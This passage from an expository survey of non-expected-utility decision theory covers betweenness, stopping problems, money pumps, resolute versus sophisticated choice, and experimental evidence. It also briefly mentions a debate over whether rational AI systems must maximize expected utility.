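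They show that if a player applies the same preference before and after the toss, as Karni and Safra's player does, quasi-convexity makes every mixed strategy in a Nash equilibrium dynamically consistent. Under quasi-convexity, a mixture is never better than the best move in it. The player therefore has no reason to mix in a worse move, and she is willing to make whichever move the toss selects.

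But with quasi-convex players there may be no equilibrium. In a game like one that Dekel and colleagues use, Up pays a player 100 if her opponent plays Left, and Down pays her 400 if the opponent plays Right. Otherwise she gets nothing and the opponent wins. One of the two players would want to switch from any pair of definite moves, so an equilibrium would require her to randomize. If she has the pessimistic preference, Up and Down are equally good when the opponent plays Left with a probability of about 0.74. Each is then worth 59 to her, but a coin toss between them is worth only 54, so she won't toss. Vincent Crawford had shown that an equilibrium in beliefs still exists, in which the probabilities describe what the opponent expects her to do and she does not randomize.

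Quasi-concavity removes this obstacle, as it did in the auctions, but the player may again plan moves that she won't make. Karni and Safra let her consider only mixed strategies that she would carry out, but then her best strategy can change abruptly. The optimistic searcher may toss a coin at an offer of exactly 75, for a value of 81.25. At 75.01, she is no longer willing to reject, so she must accept, and the value drops to 75.01. The standard existence proof does not allow such jumps. Quasi-convexity rules them out by making the coin toss worth no more than 75. Dekel and colleagues therefore assume both properties, which together are betweenness, to guarantee an equilibrium in strategies that players will carry out.

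Another solution is to drop the reduction of compound lotteries. Suppose the searcher replaces each lottery the coin might give her with the sure amount she considers equally good before evaluating the toss. Accepting and rejecting are each worth 75, so the toss is also worth 75 and she has no reason to repeat it. With this method, which Segal developed, equilibria exist and players carry them out without further restrictions on their preferences. But this holds only if a player thinks of her own randomization as coming before her opponent's. If she thinks of it as coming after, the standard existence proof works in every game only if she maximizes expected utility.

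### Another route to betweenness

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, reach the same condition from the opposite starting point. Their agent always carries out the plan it initially ranks first. If it were also fully consequentialist, it would have to maximize expected utility, so they look for weaker requirements on its later choices.

Gul and Lantto call one of their conditions weak consequentialism. If every option at a later decision point was also available at the start, and one of them was the best option available at the start, then choosing it must still be optimal. Mark Machina had defended agents that let past risks influence their choices. Gul and Lantto reply that in this case the agent has no reason for disappointment, because it can still have what it most wanted, and no reason for elation, because it has gained no new options.

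Their proof uses a tree that in effect offers a second toss. Suppose the optimistic searcher can take 75 or toss a coin. If the coin lands tails, she gets the even chance of 100. If it lands heads, she can take 75 or toss a second coin between the same two options. Her best plan is to toss once and take 75 on heads, which is worth 81.25. But on heads she can again choose a coin toss, which was the best lottery available at the start, so weak consequentialism requires that tossing again also be optimal. Judged from the start, a plan to toss again on heads gives her the even chance of 100 three quarters of the time and is worth only 79.7, so her preference cannot satisfy the requirement. A similar argument rules out preferences under which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is worse than either.

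A second requirement is that the agent be able to plan for each contingency separately. If someone considers it optimal to drive in rain and cycle in sun, and also optimal to take the bus in rain and walk in sun, then driving in rain and walking in sun must be optimal too. A third requirement is that the agent behave in each decision tree as if it maximized expected utility, though its utility function may differ from tree to tree. Gul and Lantto prove that each of the three requirements is equivalent to betweenness for an agent that keeps to its initial ranking, given continuity and a preference for stochastically dominant lotteries.

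Betweenness is thus attractive whether agents re-evaluate their plans, like Karni and Safra's, or stick to them, like Gul and Lantto's. Neither result shows that people satisfy it, and Gul and Lantto describe the experimental evidence as inconclusive. As in the auctions, an agent that satisfies betweenness and re-evaluates its initial plan may still depart from it.

### Later models of stopping

Later work applies the same foresight to gamblers and investors who distort probabilities. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, describe two extreme results by Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack. A naive gambler who gives enough extra weight to small chances of large gains never stops, because another gamble always offers such a chance. A sophisticated gambler who gives enough extra weight to small chances of large losses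 never starts. Any plan to stop at an upper or a lower limit becomes unattractive near the upper limit, where it offers a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. She knows she would abandon the plan there, so she does not begin it.

Huang and colleagues find less extreme behavior when an asset's value grows by random percentages and the distortion takes other forms. Both types may then start and later stop at a threshold. Huang and colleagues find the sophisticated rule by starting with some stopping rule and checking, at each value of the asset, whether stopping now is better than continuing under that rule. This gives a new rule, and they repeat the step until the rule no longer changes. One round is sometimes enough when they start from the naive rule.

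Foresight also matters when the agent does not know the probabilities. In *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty*, Auster and Kellner (2023) consider a start-up that improves its product while it waits to launch but may lose the market to a competitor. The firm has several models of the market and judges each plan by its worst case among them. As time passes, a different model may become the worst case. If the payoff from launching differs across models, a naive firm may wait too long. A sophisticated firm foresees the delay and may launch early to prevent it, even though it would rather wait a little.

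As the difference between the models' payoffs shrinks to zero, the sophisticated firm's launch date approaches the date it would choose if the payoffs were the same. The naive firm instead jumps from waiting too long to launching early. In this setting, an outsider who knows the firm's models only roughly can therefore predict a sophisticated firm better than a naive one.

In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) study a shopper who can inspect several products at a cost and wants to minimize the largest regret she could feel. When inspection costs are similar, she randomizes the order of inspection, because with a fixed order she would have to pay to inspect every product if the only good one came last. With many products and nearly equal costs, she almost never starts searching. The main results for equal costs hold even if she can revise her plan along the way.

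Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, question backward induction, which compares stopping now only with stopping at the next point where the agent will actually stop. They propose that the agent continue as long as some later stopping point, up to the one the solution prescribes, is at least as good as stopping now. This definition also works in continuous time, and unlike backward induction, it gives solutions that change in a consistent direction as the time limit grows.

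However, Jin and Yang's definition gives up part of what Karni and Safra meant by consistency. With three draws available at 20 each, the harsh pessimist does not search under backward induction, because she would go on to make up to three draws, a plan worth −3.75. Under Jin and Yang's definition, she searches because a single draw would be worth 5, even though she will not stop after one.

### Stopping in the laboratory

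Viefers and Strack (2014), in *Too Proud to Stop*, had subjects watch a randomly moving value and decide when to pay a fixed fee to cash it in. The value rose or fell by a constant factor each period, and each period the round might end with no payment. Expected utility implies that a subject should stop the first time the value reaches a reservation level, and so never at a value below an earlier peak. Over 65 rounds, subjects' stopping points varied widely, and most of their decisions were not time-consistent in this sense. Many who had let a high value pass waited for it to return. A model of regret fitted this behavior better than expected utility did.

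We cannot tell from such data what people would have chosen if they could have committed themselves. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Prize–Probability Tradeoff in Stopping Problems*, Antler and Arad asked students in Tel Aviv to choose binding rules. In each of 36 problems, students faced a long series of bets that won or lost one unit, and chose one of five rules for stopping at a given total gain or loss. Two rules had a larger limit on gains, two had a larger limit on losses, and one was symmetric. The odds were slightly unfavorable in the first half of the experiment and slightly favorable in the second.

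More students consistently chose the larger loss limit than consistently chose the larger gain limit. A larger loss limit makes a small win more likely. Antler and Arad then tested which theory best predicted each student's choices, allowing ties. In the main treatment, a two-step rule of thumb best predicted the choices of 69% of the students, and prospect theory those of 33%. No other theory, including expected utility and the rank-dependent family, did so for more than 3%. This is a problem for applying Karni and Safra's model to such choices, because the model starts from a stable preference over lotteries.

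Antler and Arad also report a 2021 study by Rawley Heimer and colleagues that compares investors' plans with their later behavior. The most common plan, made by 46% of the investors, set a larger limit on gains than on losses, while 32% planned the reverse. The investors' actual trades showed the opposite pattern. Behaviorally consistent investors would show no such gap between their plans and their trades.

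## Money pumps, dominated choices and rival remedies

The conflict between plans and later choices is also the basis of an argument that rational agents must maximize expected utility. Lotito reports that Mark Machina, who defends preferences that violate independence, considered it one of the most "formidable" arguments against such preferences. The argument combines a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988 with the claim that others can exploit anyone who violates independence.

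### From consistent plans to independence

The core of the proof starts with an agent that prefers D to C and has some chance of reaching a choice between them, but otherwise gets B. By consequentialism, it will take D at that choice, whatever B is. By dynamic consistency, it must also prefer the plan to take D at the start. By reduction, the plans to take D and to take C are the lotteries that mix D with B and C with B, so the agent prefers the mixture with D. This holds for every B and every positive chance of reaching the choice, which is the independence axiom. As Gul and Lantto state the result, an agent with a complete and continuous ranking of lotteries must then maximize expected utility.

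In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) lists reduction as a separate premise because writers often leave it unstated. Hammond and Zank later used a similar list, with "separability" in place of consequentialism.

Hammond's own consequentialism is stronger than the version used so far. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, explains that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behavior must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape. Karni and Safra's agent violates this requirement because it chooses differently in a tree than from a list of binding plans. It satisfies only the weaker requirement that each choice depend on what can still happen.

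### The simple pump

Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, describes the usual way to exploit such agents. A trader charges the agent to change its plan before a coin toss, and again to change back after the toss.

Suppose the pessimistic agent holds a ticket that pays 300 if a coin lands heads, which it values at 100. Before the toss, the trader offers to replace the 300 with C, an 80% chance of 420, for a fee of 2. A naive agent accepts, because the new ticket is worth 103 to it after the fee. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to replace C with 300 for a fee of 10. The agent accepts again, because it values C at 280 and the trade leaves it with 290. It now has the 300 that its original ticket would have paid, but has spent 12 on fees.

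A behaviorally consistent agent that knows both offers are coming refuses the first. It foresees that it would then accept the second, leaving it with a gamble that pays 288 on heads and loses 2 on tails. It values that gamble at 94.7, less than the ticket it already has. Foresight protects the agent only against offers it expects, so if the second offer comes as a surprise, this agent also pays 12.

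### Paying to be bound

In the original tree, the consistent agent can lose money even when it knows everything in advance. Suppose that before the agent chooses between Up and Down, someone offers to bind it to C for a fee of 2. "Up, then C" is worth 103 after the fee and Down is worth 102, so the agent pays and goes Up. It ends up with 418 or a loss of 2. Going Up and choosing C without paying would have left it with 420 or nothing, which is 2 more in every case.

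Etchart-Vincent had already distinguished this kind of loss from the usual money pump. For example, people pay a subscription to a weight-loss club to make themselves eat less, and someone who throws out all their wine to avoid drinking it may get a reputation for being inhospitable.

Kendiukhov first wrote that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan they will abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on the post. He wrote that, on the usual definition, agents fall for a money pump if they know the decision problem in advance and still end up "paying for something they could have kept for free", and that sophisticated choosers who violate independence sometimes do this. Kendiukhov agreed. Sophisticated choice prevents exploitation through a series of trades the agent accepts one by one, but it can still lead to a plan that is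 worse than another available from the start. According to a correction to the post, sophisticated choice is also exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

The disagreement is over whether the agent could have had C for free. A defender of Karni and Safra can answer that it could not, because the agent would not have carried out the plan "Up, then C", and the fee bought a commitment it otherwise lacked. That answer is convincing if the selves really are separate players, since the first self then pays to control someone else. But Karni and Safra's model is meant to describe one person, and nothing outside that person prevents them from choosing C. The fee of 2 is therefore a money pump by Thornley's definition, which concerns a single agent.

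Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps matter much in practice, because competition among would-be exploiters should push their gains toward zero and victims can break off the deal once they notice what is happening. Competition might also make commitment cheap in the tree. But if nobody sells commitment, the agent goes Down and forgoes its best plan, even with no exploiter present.

### Refusing free information

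Machina raised a related objection, that a sophisticated agent may avoid free information. Suppose the pessimistic agent has to go Up. If it must choose between C and D before the coin toss, it chooses C, for a value of 105. If it chooses after seeing the result, it will take D, which it values at only 100 before the toss. It would therefore pay up to 5 to choose before the toss. An expected utility agent would never pay for this, because it could wait for the result and still choose as it had planned.

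According to Lotito, Karni and Safra reply that the first self is precommitting. It wants to settle the matter before a later self with different priorities can decide. Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden used the same idea to interpret some of their experimental results from 1998 as sophisticated behavior. The reply makes sense of the agent's conduct, but the agent is again paying to bind itself to C, this time by choosing before the toss, when it could have bound itself for free.

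### When foresight does worse than naivety

In the original tree, the consistent agent does better than the naive one by its initial ranking. But Valentino Dardanoni showed in 1990 that behavioral consistency can lead to an outcome that every self likes less than the result of naive choice. Paul Grout had found in 1982 that naive choice can do better when an agent's tastes change over time. Dardanoni extended the result to an agent who faces risk but whose preferences stay the same.

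Adding one more choice to the tree is enough to produce this effect for the pessimistic agent. Suppose C now gives the agent an 80% chance of reaching a third choice and a 20% chance of nothing. At the third choice, it can take 420 for certain or a 50% chance of 1,230.

| Where the agent stands | Continue and take the 1,230 gamble | Continue and take 420 | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 136.7 | 105 | 102 (Down) |
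| At the second choice | 307.5 | 280 | 300 (D) |
| At the third choice | 410 | 420 | – |

The naive agent goes Up because it plans to take the gamble on 1,230. At the second choice it still plans to gamble, so it turns down 300. At the third choice it changes its mind and takes 420. The plan it ends up following is worth 105 when judged from the start.

The consistent agent knows that it would take 420 at the third choice. Continuing at the second choice is therefore worth only 280, so it would stop there and take 300. From the start, that plan is worth 100, so it goes Down and gets 102. The first self would have preferred the naive agent's plan, which is worth 105. The later selves would have preferred it too, because it would have given them prospects worth 280 and 420 when they chose. The naive agent avoids stopping too early at the second choice because it has a mistaken belief about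 the third. Only an agent that had already lost one of the chance draws would wish it had gone Down.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's resolute agent avoids these losses. In the original tree it goes Up and then takes C because that was the plan. It would not pay anyone to bind it to C, and it has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. But at the later choice it takes C, which it would value at 280 in a fresh decision, when it could have 300. One commenter on Kendiukhov's post argues that such an agent gives up money it could have had, which is also the problem with falling for a money pump.

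Thornley cites a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If the agent still prefers D when it takes C, it acts against its preferences, which seems irrational. If it has come to prefer C, its success does not vindicate the preferences it had before.

Kendiukhov answers with an example from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by Ole Peters and collaborators. In it, an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Such an agent always cares about the whole path of its wealth, so it neither changes its preferences nor acts against them. The commenter who complained of money left on the table points out that expected utility maximizers also stick to their plans. To support resolute choice, the example would need a point at which the agent would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh, but keeps to its plan anyway.

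According to Etchart-Vincent, McClennen argues that the selves cooperate because each expects to gain. In the tree, the later self does gain if the first self trusts it to choose C, because without that trust the first self goes Down and the later self never gets a prospect worth 280. But once the agent reaches the later choice, it has already had this benefit, and switching to D is worth another 20.

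Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle from 1983 has the same structure. A person will receive a large prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and the prize arrives before the time comes to drink. It is hard to see how someone who knows this could form the intention. The psychologist George Ainslie offers the partial answer that people keep private rules because breaking a rule once makes it easier to break again. This gives an agent a reason to take C if it expects many similar choices, but not if the tree contains only one such choice.

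### Counting risks already borne

Under Machina's remedy, the agent evaluates C and D at the later choice as parts of the lottery it faced at the start, including the 50% chance of nothing that it has since escaped. It compares 105 with 100, just as it did then, and takes C because it prefers C, so it does not have to resist temptation. Machina describes past risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant.

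Machina illustrates this with a mother who has one indivisible gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss because, he says, their mother prefers tossing to giving Abigail the gift. She refuses because he has had his chance. Gul and Lantto reply that the example is appealing because of fairness between the children, which may matter less when a single person chooses among gambles.

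The remedy also conflicts with backward induction, which finds the best move at the last choice without considering how the agent got there, because Machina's agent has to take that history into account. With the pessimistic preference, it takes C if its chance of reaching the later choice was below 75%, and D if it was higher. Etchart-Vincent notes that such an agent may have to compare a huge number of complete strategies, although Machina and Peter Wakker have proposed ways of updating preferences that reduce the work. The agent also has to decide where its tree began, because if it entered the tree by winning an earlier gamble, the odds of that gamble could change its choice too.

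Thornley prefers to treat the influence of the past as part of the outcomes. Getting nothing may be more disappointing when the chance of it was 1% than when it was 90%. If so, these are different outcomes, and the usual Allais choices do not violate independence. Hammond's framework likewise requires counting anything relevant to a decision among its consequences. Kendiukhov objects that if outcomes may include such feelings, any choice can satisfy the independence axiom.

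An agent can also give up reduction, as in Segal's method from the previous section. The agent would replace C with a sure 280 before evaluating the coin toss, which makes "Up, then C" worth about 93 and leaves "Up, then D" at 100. The initial ranking then agrees with the later choice, and the agent has no reason to pay for a commitment to C. But the agent values a 40% chance of 420 at 105 when one draw decides the outcome and at about 93 when two draws do.

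These alternatives bear on a debate about advanced AI. Kendiukhov observes that much work on AI alignment assumes that sufficiently rational systems maximize expected utility. He argues that they need not do so to avoid exploitation, since a resolute system can violate independence safely. His post also quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who rejects expected utility because the arguments for it assume that agents stop caring about possibilities once an observation rules them out. In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the argument from exploitation fails. Thornley's objection narrows Kendiukhov's claim, because a system that merely foresees its own choices could still pay for commitments it should not need.

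### What people do

Few people seem to behave as Karni and Safra's model describes. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) report an experiment that recorded both people's decisions and how they valued the problems they faced. They found that most subjects were either naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and that very few were sophisticated.

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested which premise people give up when they don't know the probabilities. They had 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet on the color of a card drawn from a bag of 200, half with odd numbers and half with even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow ones, in an unknown proportion that was the same for both halves. A correct bet paid €10.

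Subjects first chose one color to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Someone who dislikes unknown odds could bet on blue for odd and yellow for even, a combination that won on exactly 67 of the 200 cards. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even, and subjects chose again. Now a bet on blue or yellow had unknown odds, while a bet on red had a known 33 in 100 chance of winning. A dynamically consistent subject would keep the color she had chosen. A consequentialist who dislikes unknown odds would switch to red, as she would with an ordinary bag of 100 cards.

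About a third of the subjects were averse to unknown odds. Most of them behaved as consequentialists, and they violated dynamic consistency about twice as often as they violated consequentialism. About two thirds of the 42% who were neutral about unknown odds satisfied both. These results count against resolute choice and Machina's remedy as descriptions of most people who dislike unknown odds. They don't favor behavioral consistency over naive choice, because behaviorally consistent and naive agents would both hedge when the first choice was binding and bet on red after the announcement. Evidence about unknown odds also may not apply to lotteries with known probabilities.

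*When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014) tested the premises with known probabilities. More than a quarter of its subjects satisfied independence in one-stage lotteries but violated two of the dynamic conditions. An expected utility agent would satisfy independence and all the dynamic conditions, so these subjects' rankings of simple lotteries do not predict their choices in a decision tree.
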